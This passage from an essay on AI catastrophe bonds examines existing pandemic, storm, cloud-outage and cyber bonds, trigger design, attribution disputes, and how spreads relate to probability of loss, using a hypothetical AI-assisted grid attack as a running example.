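Bondholders lost $132.5 million of this payout, according to ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020), so they kept almost 60% of their principal in a global pandemic. The swap money arrived on April 24, and the bond money was due in mid-May. The 64 recipient countries had all of it by the end of September.

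Critics had attacked the bonds well before then. An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo had not triggered a payout because the bonds required cases or deaths in more than one country, the World Bank's Michael Bennett told Strohecker in 2019. Larry Summers, a former World Bank chief economist, called the bonds "financial goofiness" (World Economic Forum, 2020). GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* quotes Olga Jonas of Harvard, who argued that making the bonds attractive to investors had meant making a payout less likely.

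In the bonds' defence, the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world total, when Covid-19 met the last condition. The money was therefore not especially late for the places it was supposed to help, although low case counts may partly reflect a lack of testing. The payout was also almost twice the $107.2 million donors had paid in premiums. But 12 weeks is a long wait for money to contain an outbreak. The World Bank did not renew the cover when it expired in July 2020.

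The conditions also make the price hard to use as a measure of pandemic risk. Most people would expect a pandemic bond to cover an outbreak like the one in Congo, but investors only needed to charge for the risk that one would cross a border. An AI bond that paid out only after a minimum number of deaths, damage in several countries and proof of autonomous behaviour would have the same problem.

#### Jamaica's storm bond

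In April 2024 the World Bank issued a $150 million bond to cover Jamaica against named storms until December 2027, at a spread of 7% (World Bank 2024). The trigger divides the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold. The bond pays if a storm crosses a box with a pressure at or below that box's threshold, because lower pressure means a stronger storm. The payout runs from 30% to 100% of the principal. Artemis put the modelled chance of any payout at 2.34% a year.

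Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in July 2024. Officials declared the whole island a disaster area, but Jamaica's catastrophe bond paid nothing, as Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) notes. To trigger a payment, the storm's pressure had to fall to 950 millibars in one of the two map areas it crossed or 940 in the other. It was about 959 at the storm's closest approach, according to Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*. CVF-V20's *Insights* (2024), from a group of countries vulnerable to climate change, called on the World Bank to make the payment conditions more flexible.

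Meenan calculates in *Hurricane Beryl* that Jamaica would have received at least $45 million from its catastrophe bond if the storm had passed 15 kilometres further north or its pressure had been 10 millibars lower. Even so, Meenan argues that this was not basis risk. Jamaica bought the bond for storms severe enough to be expected about once in 42 years, whereas Beryl was only the fifth most costly in 25 years relative to the size of the economy. The government faced an estimated $85–200 million in costs and could draw on a $207 million credit line, a $26.9 million insurance payout and its own reserves.

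Twenty-five years is too short a record to say much about a once-in-42-years storm, but the Jamaican Ministry of Finance's *Update on the Disaster Risk Financing Instruments* (2024) supports Meenan. It describes the bond as protection against a Category 5 or very intense Category 4 hurricane that makes landfall. People who expected the bond to cover any serious hurricane misunderstood what Jamaica had bought.

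Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, and the country's catastrophe bond paid the full $150 million. The calculation agent used the storm's path and central pressure reported by the US National Hurricane Center (World Bank (2025)). It confirmed the payout nine days after landfall, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026). Investors had very little to dispute because the payout depended on a rigid threshold, the same one that had denied Jamaica money after Hurricane Beryl.

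A trigger for AI would need a measure of severity, but no instrument measures how bad an AI incident is the way a barometer measures a storm. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* points out that a hurricane comes from outside the insured system and that its damage grows with its physical intensity. Neither is true of a fault in a widely used model.

#### Cumulus Re

The existing bonds with triggers most like a technical AI trigger cover cloud computing failures. The reinsurer Hannover Re sponsors them under the name Cumulus Re. The bonds raised $13.75 million in April 2024 (Parametrix (2024)), $20 million in 2025 and $35 million in 2026. Parametrix, which continuously monitors cloud services, designed the trigger and acts as calculation agent.

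The 2026 bond covers a sustained outage at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud in certain American and European regions. Parametrix's *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger* (2026) explains that the regions fall into three tiers with different payout formulas. The earlier bonds required an outage of more than 24 hours. Artemis' *Cumulus Re (Series 2026-1)* (2026) reports that the waiting time has changed, but the new figure is not public.

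The trigger had its most visible test on October 20, 2025, when an Amazon outage affected over 70,000 organisations, by CyberCube's estimate in Actuarial Review's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD Outages*. The bond did not pay. Almost 15 hours passed between Amazon's first report and full recovery, but services were completely unavailable for only about 2.5 hours. Artemis' *Amazon AWS outage not a catastrophe for parametric cyber* (2025) explains that the trigger considers severity as well as duration. Some companies could still have had valid claims on ordinary cyber policies, which often start to pay after 8 to 12 hours. Hannover Re wanted cover against a far larger accumulation of claims, so the trigger seems to have worked as intended.

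The harder cases are still untested. For example, a 20-hour outage on a busy trading day could cost more than a 30-hour outage over a weekend, but only the longer one would have passed the 24-hour threshold.

A firm like Parametrix could monitor frontier models in much the same way, without relying on the developers' logs. The resulting bond would put a price on the risk of outages. In the invented attack, however, the model ran without interruption while the criminals used it, so a bond on its availability would have paid nothing.

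A trigger can also be clear to investors without being public. Parametrix, for example, would not discuss the details of Cumulus Re's trigger with Artemis. A government that wanted to learn from an AI bond's price would need to know the exact terms, so it should insist that the sponsor publish them.

### Industry losses and modelled losses

An index trigger is based on total losses across the insurance industry. Verisk's Property Claim Services, which estimates such losses, calls a cyber event a catastrophe when insured losses exceed $250 million. Swiss Re's cyber bond of December 2023 used an industry-loss index from another provider, PERILS (Geneva Association). Basis risk is higher than with an indemnity trigger because an insurer may lose far more or less than its expected share of the total. An index trigger is harder to manipulate, though, because no single company supplies most of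 the figures.

With an index, nobody would have to decide which AI developer was responsible. Reti and Weil see a drawback in this, because a careless developer would share the cost of its failures with the others. A government interested in the danger from the whole industry might find the combined price more useful than a separate one for each company.

But an industry index usually counts insured losses, and most cyber policies exclude attacks on critical infrastructure. In the invented case, insurers pay $2 billion of the $10 billion. If new AI exclusions reduced this to $900 million, which is below the attachment point, the bond would pay nothing after the same attack. Its price could then fall because insurers had withdrawn cover, and an observer might conclude that AI had become safer.

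A modelled-loss trigger avoids the wait for claims. The calculation agent enters data about the disaster into a model that the parties agreed on before the sale, and the model's estimate determines the payout. This works reasonably well for storms, because engineers understand how wind damages buildings. Cyber models are much less certain. Four days after the Amazon outage, CyberCube put insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million (Jain (2025), in *CyberCube estimates preliminary AWS outage loss range of $38-581m*). A bond that attached at $250 million would have paid under the highest estimate but not the lowest.

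A contract can specify one figure from one version of the model, which makes the result definite but doesn't make it accurate. In the invented case, the model estimates $4 billion and insurers actually pay $2 billion, so investors lose three times as much as they would with the index. Investors would have to price the model's likely errors as well as the danger from AI. A sponsor could also look for a model that gives high estimates after a disaster, although investors would probably notice and charge more.

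### Escrow until judgment

Reti and Weil think the most practical early design may combine triggers. For example, a technical failure could move the money into escrow, and a court would later decide whether to release it. In the invented case, the money would go into escrow after 72 hours without power. Investors could not withdraw it when the bond matured. Victims would know the money was there, but they would have to wait for the court unless the contract released some of it immediately.

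The escrow would also help separate the chance of an attack from the chance that the developer is found liable, which a bond's price usually combines. Before an attack, a 0.3% yearly chance of losing money could mean a 1% chance of an attack and a 30% chance that the court then finds the developer liable, or a 0.5% chance of an attack and a 60% chance of liability. Once the money is in escrow, the attack has happened and only the verdict is uncertain. If the bond then traded at $70 per $100 of principal, investors would be putting the chance of liability at roughly 30%, ignoring interest and their charge for risk. Observers could use this estimate to interpret the prices of similar bonds, but it would be available only after an attack.

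### Disputes over attribution

Any trigger specific to AI requires somebody to decide whether AI was responsible. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* distinguishes between AI as the cause of a loss, the tool behind it, the product that failed and part of the background. In the invented case, a lawyer could call the agent the cause because it sent the commands that cut the power, a tool because criminals used it, or a failed product because its safeguards didn't stop them. If the utility had ignored a known security flaw for months, its insurer might call the AI part of the background.

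The wording of the contract would determine which attacks trigger payment. If it covers any attack "involving AI", investors could lose their money over an attack in which a criminal used a chatbot only to translate an email. The bond's price would then be close to the price of cyber risk in general. If the contract requires that the attack could not have succeeded without AI, experts would have to judge what skilled criminals could have done on their own. They might disagree for years, and the price would partly reflect how investors expected the dispute to be resolved.

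Tracing the attack to one developer may be harder still. The criminals could have used several models, or a modified copy of a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer often has the best evidence in its logs, but admitting responsibility could expose it to $10 billion in claims while bringing it only $200 million from the bond, so it would probably rather lose the payout.

The identity of the human attacker matters because conventional insurance does not cover cyberattacks that a state directs or controls. Pain reports that investors in cyber bonds worry about disputes over such exclusions, partly because the law on attribution is unsettled. If the criminals turned out to work for a foreign intelligence service, a bond with a war exclusion might pay nothing. Investors' $200 million would then depend on who was responsible, and the government with the best intelligence on that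 might prefer to keep it secret or avoid accusing another state.

These conditions can reduce the chance of a payout far below the chance of a disaster. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack on the grid. Investigators can prove that AI played the required role in 70% of cases, trace it to this developer in 30% of those, and rule out a state in half of the remainder. The yearly chance of a payout is then

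1% × 70% × 30% × 50% ≈ 0.1%.

An observer who took the 0.1% as the risk of an AI-assisted attack would underestimate that risk by a factor of ten. To correct for this, the observer would have to estimate the three percentages, which are hardly easier to judge than the original 1%.

A bond that pays for any long power cut avoids these disputes, but its price mostly reflects the risk of storms. A reasonable compromise would be to require a cyberattack without requiring proof of AI's role, and to omit the war exclusion if investors would accept that. The price would then reflect the risk of attacks with and without AI, but investigators would have much less to establish. If the price rose while AI systems were getting better at hacking, that would be some evidence, though not proof, that AI was the reason.

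### Where shared models fit

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* ranks six arrangements. The table lists the evidence of a loss that each would require and the main difficulty with each.

| Arrangement | Evidence that a loss has occurred | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model providers promise to compensate customers | A claim under the provider's terms | Does not help when many insurers face claims at once |
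| 2. Companies use several providers | An outage report, a breach of the service agreement or a failed test of the backup | The backup may exist only on paper |
| 3. Companies form a mutual or similar insurer | Members' claims for agreed types of AI incident | Works best if members face similar risks |
| 4. Insurers form a reinsurance pool | Total claims from an incident at a named provider | Hard to define who belongs in the pool |
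| 5. Investors buy catastrophe bonds | An outage, withdrawal or suspension of a model, or a total of claims | The trigger may miss the actual loss |
| 6. The government provides a backstop | Official certification and insured losses above a threshold | Needs political support |

The order is a judgement about which arrangements face the fewest obstacles, and the paper has no data to test it. According to the paper, pools, bonds and backstops will probably need more incident data first.

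A reinsurance pool would need to trace claims to a provider, as would a bond with a claims threshold. The pool may still be easier to start because its members can settle unclear cases among themselves and adjust the rules later, while bond investors need the trigger defined before they buy. For simple outages, though, the paper's ranking may be too pessimistic about bonds. Hannover Re found investors for Cumulus Re before any cloud outage had caused a catastrophic loss, because Parametrix had data on thousands of smaller outages. A similar bond on model outages would not need a much better record, but it would not cover losses from models that give harmful answers or help criminals while working normally.

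### Standard or custom triggers

Papyshev and colleagues would let each developer write its own trigger, so the terms can change as fast as the technology. Hannover Re already benefits from this kind of flexibility with its Cumulus Re bond, which lasts only a year. At each renewal, it can adjust the regions and waiting time to suit the policies it needs to protect. A standards committee would probably take longer to agree on a change.

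The cost is that prices from different years no longer measure the same thing. Jamaica's bonds illustrate this even though both cover hurricanes and use a pressure grid:

| | 2024 bond | 2026 bond |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $150 million | $200 million |
| Modelled yearly chance of any payout | 2.34% | 3.86% |
| Modelled expected loss per year | 1.5% | 2.48% |
| Spread | 7% | 6.75% |

The modelled chance of a payout rose by almost two thirds after Melissa, even though the spread fell slightly. Someone who compared only the spreads might conclude that investors thought a severe hurricane had become slightly less likely. The World Bank had also changed modelling firms, so these figures don't show how much of the rise came from the bond's terms and how much from the new model. An outsider would have even less information about an AI bond, because there is no established model of AI disaster risk.

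For a government that wants a market price for AI disaster risk, a standard trigger is worth some loss of flexibility. Every developer's bond could cover the same few events, such as a cyberattack that leaves a million customers without power for 72 hours. Developers that needed protection against something else could buy it separately. A standard trigger would eventually go out of date, for instance if utilities learned to restore power within two days after most attacks. The organisation that sets the trigger could then introduce a new version while bonds with the old one were still trading. Investors would price both for a year or two, and observers could use the difference to compare new prices with earlier ones.

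## How much of the spread is probability of loss

A standard trigger would settle which event the bond covers, but the spread would still combine two things:

spread = expected loss + risk load.

An observer sees only the total spread, not how much of it covers expected loss. Suppose an AI bond has a spread of 12% and its investors lose either everything or nothing. Its expected loss then equals the yearly probability of a payout, so dividing the spread by the right multiple (the ratio of spread to expected loss) gives that probability. A multiple of 2 implies 6% a year, 4 implies 3%, 6 implies 2% and 10 implies 1.2%. Investors have bought catastrophe bonds at multiples across this range and beyond it.

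The spread sets a rough upper limit on the probability investors assign to a loss, but no comparable lower limit. Investors who put the probability above 12% would expect to lose money at this price, so they would have little reason to buy unless the bond offset some other risk they held. If investors can lose part of their principal, the observer also has to know how much, because an expected loss of 3% could be a 3% chance of losing everything or a 6% chance of losing half.

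### Formulas for the risk load

One way to narrow the range is to study what investors charged for risks that modelling firms had already measured. Lane (2000), in *Pricing Risk Transfer Transactions*, did this for 16 bonds and tranches (separately priced slices of one deal) sold between March 1999 and March 2000. Lane's formula uses the frequency of loss, which is the yearly probability that investors lose anything, and its severity, which is the average share of principal they lose when they do:

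risk load = 0.55 × frequency^0.495 × severity^0.574.

This gives a risk load of 7.7 percentage points for the hurricane bond in the worked example, which has a frequency of 3% and a severity of two thirds. That is close to the 8 points assumed in the example.

The exponent on frequency is about a half, so an event four times as likely carries only about twice the risk load. The spread is therefore a much higher multiple of expected loss for rare events. For an all-or-nothing bond, the formula gives a spread of 17.5% at a probability of 5%, a multiple of 3.5. At a probability of 0.1%, the spread is 1.9%, a multiple of 19. The multiples on actual deals varied even more. The safest tranche of Atlas Re, sponsored by the French reinsurer SCOR, had an expected loss of 0.11% and paid 2.74%, or 25 times as much. *Ambiguity Aversion, Generalized Esscher Transform and Catastrophe Risk Pricing* (Zhu,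 2007) describes the same pattern and finds no apparent link between the multiple and the severity of loss.

This matters for AI because AI disasters are supposed to be rare. An observer who divided the 1.9% spread by a multiple of 4 would infer a probability of almost 0.5%, which is nearly five times too high.

Lane's formula explains about 84% of the variation in risk loads, which is good for a market that was four years old, but the exceptions are large. The riskiest Atlas tranche, from March 2000, and Mosaic 2B, from a year earlier, both had a modelled chance of loss a little above 5% and a severity between 54% and 60%. Yet Atlas offered a risk load of 10.95 percentage points and Mosaic 5.52. The formula also changed with the year, and on 1998 deals the exponent on severity was about 2.2.

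The Wang transform, which the actuary Shaun Wang developed, starts from theory instead. It replaces the probability of a loss with a higher, risk-adjusted one. For an all-or-nothing bond, the spread is approximately

q = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + λ),

where p is the actual probability, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and λ is the "market price of risk". The formula finds the point on the bell curve that corresponds to p, moves it by λ and converts it back to a probability. With p = 2% and λ = 0.45, the point moves from −2.05 to −1.60 and the spread is 5.4%.

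An observer needs λ to recover p from the spread. A 12% spread fits any of the four probabilities above, with λ at 0.38 for 6%, 0.71 for 3%, 0.88 for 2% and 1.08 for 1.2%. Burnecki and colleagues apply the transform to bonds on American storms and vary λ to see how the price responds. Theory doesn't determine λ either. Braun (2012), in *Determinants of the cat bond spread at issuance*, notes that existing financial instruments cannot replicate every insurance payoff, so even a market without arbitrage allows more than one price. Share options are different because traders can copy an option's payoff by buying and selling the share, which forces the option towards a single price.

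The transform also treats p as known. In *A Universal Framework for Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks*, Wang (2002) therefore replaces the outer normal distribution with a Student-t distribution, which has fatter tails when the estimate rests on few observations. The adjustment makes the most difference for rare events. With λ still at 0.45 and five degrees of freedom to represent scarce data, the spread rises from 3.0% to 6.0% on a 1% risk and from 0.4% to 2.3% on a 0.1% risk. Wang reports that the transform could not explain catastrophe bond spreads without this adjustment.

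Wang leaves open whether the adjustment is a more objective estimate of the probability or a form of profit. This ambiguity is a large part of the problem for an AI bond. An investor who considers yearly probabilities of 0.5% and 5% equally plausible already has an expected loss of 2.75%. If the investor demands more because the range is so wide, the extra is a charge for uncertainty, and the spread doesn't show how much of it is expected loss and how much is that charge.

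### What else moves the spread

Regressions show which other characteristics of a deal go with a high spread. Braun (2016), in *Pricing in the Primary Market for Cat Bonds*, covers virtually all tranches sold between June 1997 and December 2012. An earlier version used 356 of them and led to a model of roughly this form:

spread = a + b₁ × expected loss + b₂ × territory + b₃ × sponsor + b₄ × reinsurance prices + b₅ × corporate bond spreads + error.

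Bonds on American disasters pay more because investors already hold so many of them. Established sponsors pay less. Spreads also rise when ordinary reinsurance is expensive and when borrowing costs more for companies rated BB, the most common rating for catastrophe bonds. The bond's size, length, trigger and type of disaster made no clear difference. Only the first variable in the equation is an estimate of how much investors will lose.

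Horky, Lucey and colleagues (2025), in *When Reputation Meets Disaster*, examined sponsors more closely, using 702 bonds that 101 sponsors issued between 1997 and 2020. Most of the ten machine-learning models they tested predicted spreads better than ordinary regression did. Adding information on the reputation of sponsors and underwriters (the banks that sell the bonds) improved the predictions further. Large, experienced participants consistently paid lower spreads, and these differences mattered mostly for lower-risk bonds.

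Part of the discount for repeat sponsors may reflect lower risk, because a sponsor with a good record may handle claims more carefully than the model assumes. But an AI developer would be new to the market. If its spread fell from 12% on its first bond to 10% on its third, the fall could reflect investors' familiarity with the company rather than a lower probability of loss.

The table shows how much the choice of method matters for the 12% bond. It includes a long-run average multiple of 2.69. Morton Lane and Olivier Mahul estimated this multiple from about 250 bonds, according to StrategicRISK's *Market-based catastrophe risk price found to be 2.69 times the expected loss*.

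| Method | Implied yearly probability |
|---|---|
| Wang transform, λ = 0.45 | 5.2% |
| Long-run average multiple of 2.69 | 4.5% |
| Wang transform with five degrees of freedom | 3.7% |
| Lane's formula for 1999 | 2.7% |
| Reti and Weil's pricing, at 5 to 7 times the expected loss | 1.7% to 2.4% |

The highest figure is about three times the lowest. Every method except the last assumes that investors would treat AI risk much like hurricane risk. Buyers of cyber bonds have demanded a premium for novelty, which suggests that investors would treat AI risk differently.

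### Losses that arrive in bad times

An investor who has just lost a fifth of their savings misses the next $1,000 more than one who has not. This is the basis of a general rule in asset pricing: a loss costs more to insure if it tends to arrive when investors are already poor. For an all-or-nothing bond,

spread ≈ p × v,

where v is how much an extra dollar is worth to investors after the disaster, relative to its average worth. If the disaster leaves their other wealth untouched, v is about 1 and the spread roughly equals the probability.

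Hurricane losses are nearly unrelated to other returns, so in theory their risk load should be small. But Froot and Posner (2002) observe in *The Pricing of Event Risks with Parameter Uncertainty* that investors often seem to receive far more than the modelled probability justifies, even for events unrelated to other returns. The hurricane multiples in the formulas above must therefore mostly reflect something else, such as doubts about the model or a shortage of specialist capital.

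Investors would probably also charge for correlation, because AI shares would fall in an AI disaster, as Reti and Weil expect. If these shares make up 30% of a pension fund's investments and lose half their value, the fund loses 15% of its wealth. Under a common assumption about risk aversion (the value of an extra dollar is proportional to wealth to the power of −3), v is then about 1.6, and the fund requires a spread of 3.2% for a disaster with a 2% probability.

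The Wang transform can be used to estimate how large this charge could be. In Wang's framework, a risk's λ equals its correlation with the market multiplied by the market's λ. If the market's λ is 0.4 a year, a risk with a 2% probability of loss would have a spread of only 4.9%, even if it were perfectly correlated with the market. An investor who saw a 12% spread and believed the probability was 2% would have to attribute most of the difference to causes other than correlation.

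Specialist catastrophe bond funds might accept a lower spread on an AI bond than other investors would. They hold mainly American storm risk and few AI shares, so the bond would diversify their portfolios, and Braun's results suggest that they accept lower spreads on bonds that do this. But the pension funds that supply their money do own AI shares, and could object to the purchase.

Pricing models for catastrophe bonds usually assume that disasters and financial markets are independent, an assumption that would be wrong from the start for AI disasters. *Design and Valuation of Multi-Region CoCoCat Bonds* (Wszoła, Burnecki and colleagues, 2025) also makes this assumption, though it cites evidence for and against it. Financial trouble has affected the bonds before. Lehman Brothers was guaranteeing the collateral of four of them when it failed in 2008, and later deals used much stricter arrangements.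 *The Impact of the Financial Crisis and Natural Catastrophes on CAT Bonds* (2016) finds that the crisis significantly affected premiums in the secondary market, where investors trade existing bonds.

### Betting against technology shares

Reti and Weil reply that investors could hedge by betting against technology stocks while earning interest on the AI bond. They give no figures for this hedge.

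An investor holds $100 of the 12% bond and believes the probability of a disaster is 2%. AI shares would lose half their value in the disaster, so to hedge fully the investor needs to sell $200 of them short (borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less). If the disaster happens, the $100 gain on the shares replaces the lost principal. But if AI shares return an average of 5 percentage points a year more than safe investments, the short position loses an average of $10 a year. This would use up the bond's entire risk load, which is the $10 of expected profit left after subtracting the expected loss.

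Shorting AI shares would also add the risk of losing money in a boom. If the shares rose by 50%, the short position would lose $100, as much as the bond loses in a disaster. Put options, which pay out if shares fall below a set price, would limit this loss. But any hedge passes the risk of a crash to someone else, and the options' sellers would charge for bearing it for the same reason the bondholder did.

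I doubt hedging would remove the correlation charge from the spread, although a partial hedge could make some investors willing to buy the bond. For an observer, the options used to hedge may be useful mainly because their prices are public. Those prices would give a rough idea of what investors charge to bear the risk of a crash in AI shares, and so of how much of the bond's spread comes from correlation.

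### When money is plentiful

Spreads can also halve even if the danger doesn't fall. The average spread fell from 11.31% in January 2023, a few months after Hurricane Ian hit Florida, to 5.61% in early May 2026, according to data from the investment firm Plenum (Insurance Insider 2026, *bond sponsors adding soft market features while spreads hold up*). Artemis reports that by late August it was down to 5.05%, while the market's average expected loss was the highest since Plenum's series began in 2010. In October, spreads reached their lowest level since 2017 (Evans 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*).

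Gallagher Securities, which arranges these deals, told Artemis that investors had become more willing to buy riskier tranches, which raises the average expected loss even if hurricanes are no more frequent. Investors also charged less for each unit of modelled risk, since they took more of it for half the spread. Gallagher put multiples in early 2026 about 30% below their level two years earlier.

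The usual explanation is the supply of capital. A large disaster wipes out some investors' money and frightens others, so sponsors have to compete for what remains. Over a few quiet years, profits accumulate and new investors arrive. In Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe-Bond Risk Premia Drop to Rates Last Seen in 2022* (2026), Andy Palmer of Swiss Re attributes the fall in spreads to such inflows. Willard's *Despite softening spreads, cat bond risk premium remains among widest available* (2026) also cites record inflows. Insurance Insider's sources expected spreads to fall another 10% to 20% by the end of 2026 if no major hurricane made landfall, even though one quiet season is weak evidence that the next will be quiet.

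These swings can last longer than a bond's term. *ILS Total Returns 2026 not just a Cat Conundrum* (2026) finds that two earlier periods of low prices, 2002–2005 and 2013–2017, each lasted about four years, and that periods of high prices lasted two to three years. Prices can also move quickly. Lane (2026), in *Good News, Bad News and Old News*, reports that the average yield for bearing catastrophe risk rose from 5.14% to 5.98% in the first quarter of 2026, while the expected loss rose from 2.39% to 2.45%. Some movements within a year are seasonal, because a hurricane bond carries little risk in winter. Evans (2026), in *Cat bond risk spreads fall further in November*, saw signs that the usual decline after the hurricane season might be returning. Comparing the same month in different years removes the seasonal effect, and the fall was still steep. Artemis reports that the average spread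 above expected loss dropped by more than a percentage point between November 2024 and November 2025, to 2.56%.

If an AI bond had traded at a spread of 12% in January 2023 and then followed the market, its spread would have been about 5.4% by August 2026. An observer who estimated the probability of loss by dividing the spread by a constant multiple of 4 would have lowered the estimate from 3% to 1.3%, although investors had learned nothing about AI.

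The observer could correct for this by comparing the AI bond with hurricane bonds whose expected loss had not changed. If both spreads fell by a quarter, cheap capital would be the likely cause. If only the AI bond's spread fell, investors were probably responding to news about AI. This comparison works only if the same investors set both prices, which is a reasonable assumption for specialist funds but less so for a hedge fund that buys only AI bonds.

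Even within one market, investors can favour some contracts over others. Artemis' *Cat bond returns per-unit of risk diverge as industry-index deals slide lower* reports a comparison by Man Group, an investment manager, of multiples at issue for bonds with different triggers. The multiples differed little from about 2010 to 2020, but since then bonds that pay according to industry losses have sold at increasingly lower multiples than the rest, with the widest gap around 2024. Man Group's Andre Rzym thinks supply and demand is the more likely cause. For example, some funds may only be allowed to hold bonds of this type. Investors might also reasonably prefer these bonds because they don't depend on how one sponsor handles its claims, but that was equally true in 2015, when the multiples were similar.

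Older studies disagree about whether a bond's trigger affects its spread. *The Impact of the Financial Crisis and Natural Catastrophes on CAT Bonds* cites one that found no effect and another that found higher spreads on bonds tied to the sponsor's own losses. Switching triggers could therefore change an AI bond's spread, even if modellers considered both triggers equally likely to pay out.

### Investors' judgement or the modelling firm's

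So far the expected loss has stood for what investors believe, but it usually comes from a modelling firm. The firm simulates thousands of possible disasters, estimates the damage each would do to the insured buildings in a database, and applies the bond's terms to those estimates. Investors receive the results with the prospectus, as Global Risk Institute's *CAT Bond* explains.

Investors clearly give modelled expected losses a lot of weight, since Braun treats expected loss as the most important influence on the spread. This seems sensible for natural disasters. Artemis describes research by Lane Financial in which modelled losses came close to investors' actual losses.

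Some investors do check, as Plenum does by calculating the market's expected loss with its own method. Prices also change without any change in the models. After natural catastrophes such as Hurricane Katrina, premiums rose mainly because investors charged more for each point of modelled expected loss, according to the 2016 study. Investors may have come to suspect that the models were too optimistic, or they may have had less money to invest, and the higher charge is consistent with either explanation.

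Investors can misjudge a new and complicated risk. In 1999, the American company Koch sponsored Kelvin, the first bond on ordinary weather. One tranche paid interest for all three years but could not lose money until at least the second. Lane concludes that investors did not understand this and so paid too little for it. Koch had hoped to raise $200 million but stopped at $54 million. An AI bond with an escrow account and a disputed definition of "AI-caused" would be considerably harder to analyse than Kelvin.

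A government that infers expected loss from a bond's spread risks circular reasoning. Suppose a modelling firm puts the expected loss of an AI bond at 2%, and investors with no view of their own apply a multiple of 4, so the bond sells at a spread of 8%. An official divides by 4, gets 2% and concludes that investors agree with the modelling firm, when they have supplied only the multiple. For hurricanes, the 2% would at least be a well-tested estimate, but for AI it could be as unsupported as Reti and Weil's figure.

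There are ways to test whether investors add information to the modelling firm's estimate. If an AI bond's price falls sharply after a dangerous incident and before any modelling firm revises its estimate, at least some investors are judging the risk for themselves. A sponsor could also commission estimates from two firms and publish both. If one firm said 1% and the other 4%, investors would have no single figure to copy, and an observer who allowed for the risk load could tell from their bids which estimate they found more believable.

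### An estimate that goes out of date

Modellers can reasonably assume that Florida's hurricanes will be much the same in three years. But AI developers release new models every few months, so a three-year bond would cover systems that did not exist when the modelling firm estimated the probability of loss.

Investors would have to forecast how the probability of a disaster will change over the bond's term. If they expect it to double each year, from 1% to 2% to 4%, the average is about 2.3%. They would charge the same for expected loss if they thought the probability would stay at 2.3%, so the price of a single three-year bond would not show whether they expected the danger to remain stable or grow rapidly.

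Spreads on bonds of different lengths could show how the probability of loss changes from year to year. If that probability were 1% in the first year, 2% in the second and 4% in the third, the spread before any risk load would be 1% on a one-year bond, 1.5% on a two-year bond and 2.33% on a three-year bond. An observer could then calculate the probability for the second year as (2 × 1.5%) − 1% = 2%, and for the third as (3 × 2.33%) − (2 × 1.5%) ≈ 4%. But sponsors would need to sell several bonds with the same trigger, and a larger risk load on the longer ones would look like a rising probability of loss.

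The trading price would show any change of opinion after the sale, as Herrmann (2021) notes about catastrophe bonds in general. But anyone converting the new spread into a probability can still compare it only with the expected loss from the original sale.

An annual reset would update the contract itself. The modelling firm could, for example, recalculate the expected loss and move the attachment point to keep it constant. This would suit investors who want a bond with 2% risk, but it could hide the trend an observer cares about. If the danger doubled and the attachment point rose from $1 billion to $3 billion, the spread might not change. If the contract instead kept the attachment point and adjusted the spread by formula, it would still cover the same disaster, but the new spread would again reflect the modelling firm's opinion.

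The best reset for price discovery would be a yearly auction in which investors bid the spread they want for the next 12 months. The trigger would stay the same, and anyone who disliked the result could take their money back. This amounts to a series of one-year bonds, which might also cost less than a longer bond in calm years. Wang argues that λ grows with the square root of the time horizon, because more can change unexpectedly over a longer period. With a one-year λ of 0.4 and a constant 2% yearly probability of loss, the transform gives a spread of 4.9% on a one-year bond and about 6.8% a year on a three-year bond.

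Annual auctions would give the sponsor less security than a multi-year bond. A developer with a three-year bond keeps its cover at the agreed price even if an alarming incident happens in the first year. With annual auctions, the same incident could double the price of cover or leave the developer without any, just when it seemed most likely to need it. A developer would therefore probably prefer the longer bond, while a government that wanted an up-to-date price would prefer the auctions.

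## What cyber catastrophe bonds show

Cyber bonds are the closest thing so far to a trial of an AI bond. Cyber disasters are man-made, attackers keep changing their methods, and insurers have few large losses to learn from. AI also affects cyber risk directly, since attackers and defenders both use it. Currat, Perry and Yong (2026) explain in *Cyber insurance unpacked*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, that traditional actuarial models assume a stable distribution of losses, which cyber risk doesn't have. Investors have bought cyber bonds anyway, and modelling firms have estimated the bonds' expected losses, so an observer can see what investors charged for an unfamiliar risk.

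### The deals so far

In January 2023, Hannover Re passed $100 million of cyber risk to investors through collateralised reinsurance, according to the Geneva Association. The London insurer Beazley sold a small private bond in three tranches the same year. The first cyber bonds in the tradable Rule 144A format followed in November and December, when AXIS, Chubb, Beazley and Swiss Re raised $415 million between them.

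Beazley sold two more bonds in 2024. At the end of 2025 it raised $300 million through PoleStar Re 2026-1, described in Artemis' *Beazley secures the biggest cyber cat bond so far*. Chubb raised $150 million at about the same time, with the first tradable bond to cover cyber losses added up over a year rather than losses from single events.

| Sponsor and date | Size | Trigger | Modelled expected loss | Spread | Multiple |
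|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXIS, November 2023 | $75 million | Own losses from one event | – | – | – |
| Chubb, December 2023 | $150 million | Own losses from one event | – | – | 6.7 |
| Swiss Re, December 2023 | $50 million | US industry losses of $9 billion to $11.5 billion | – | – | – |
| Beazley, December 2023 and May 2024 | $140 million and $160 million | Own losses from one event | About 1.3% on average | About 13% on average | About 10.4 |
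| Beazley, later in 2024 | $210 million | Own losses of $800 million to $1.2 billion from one event | 0.93% | 10.5% | 11.3 |
| Beazley, December 2025, safest tranche | $140 million | Own losses of $1 billion to $1.4 billion from one event | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| Beazley, December 2025, other two tranches | $160 million together | Own losses from one event | About 1.3% and 2.1% | 9% and 10.5% | About 6.9 and 5.1 |
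| Chubb, December 2025 | $150 million | Own losses over a year | – | – | 5.4 |

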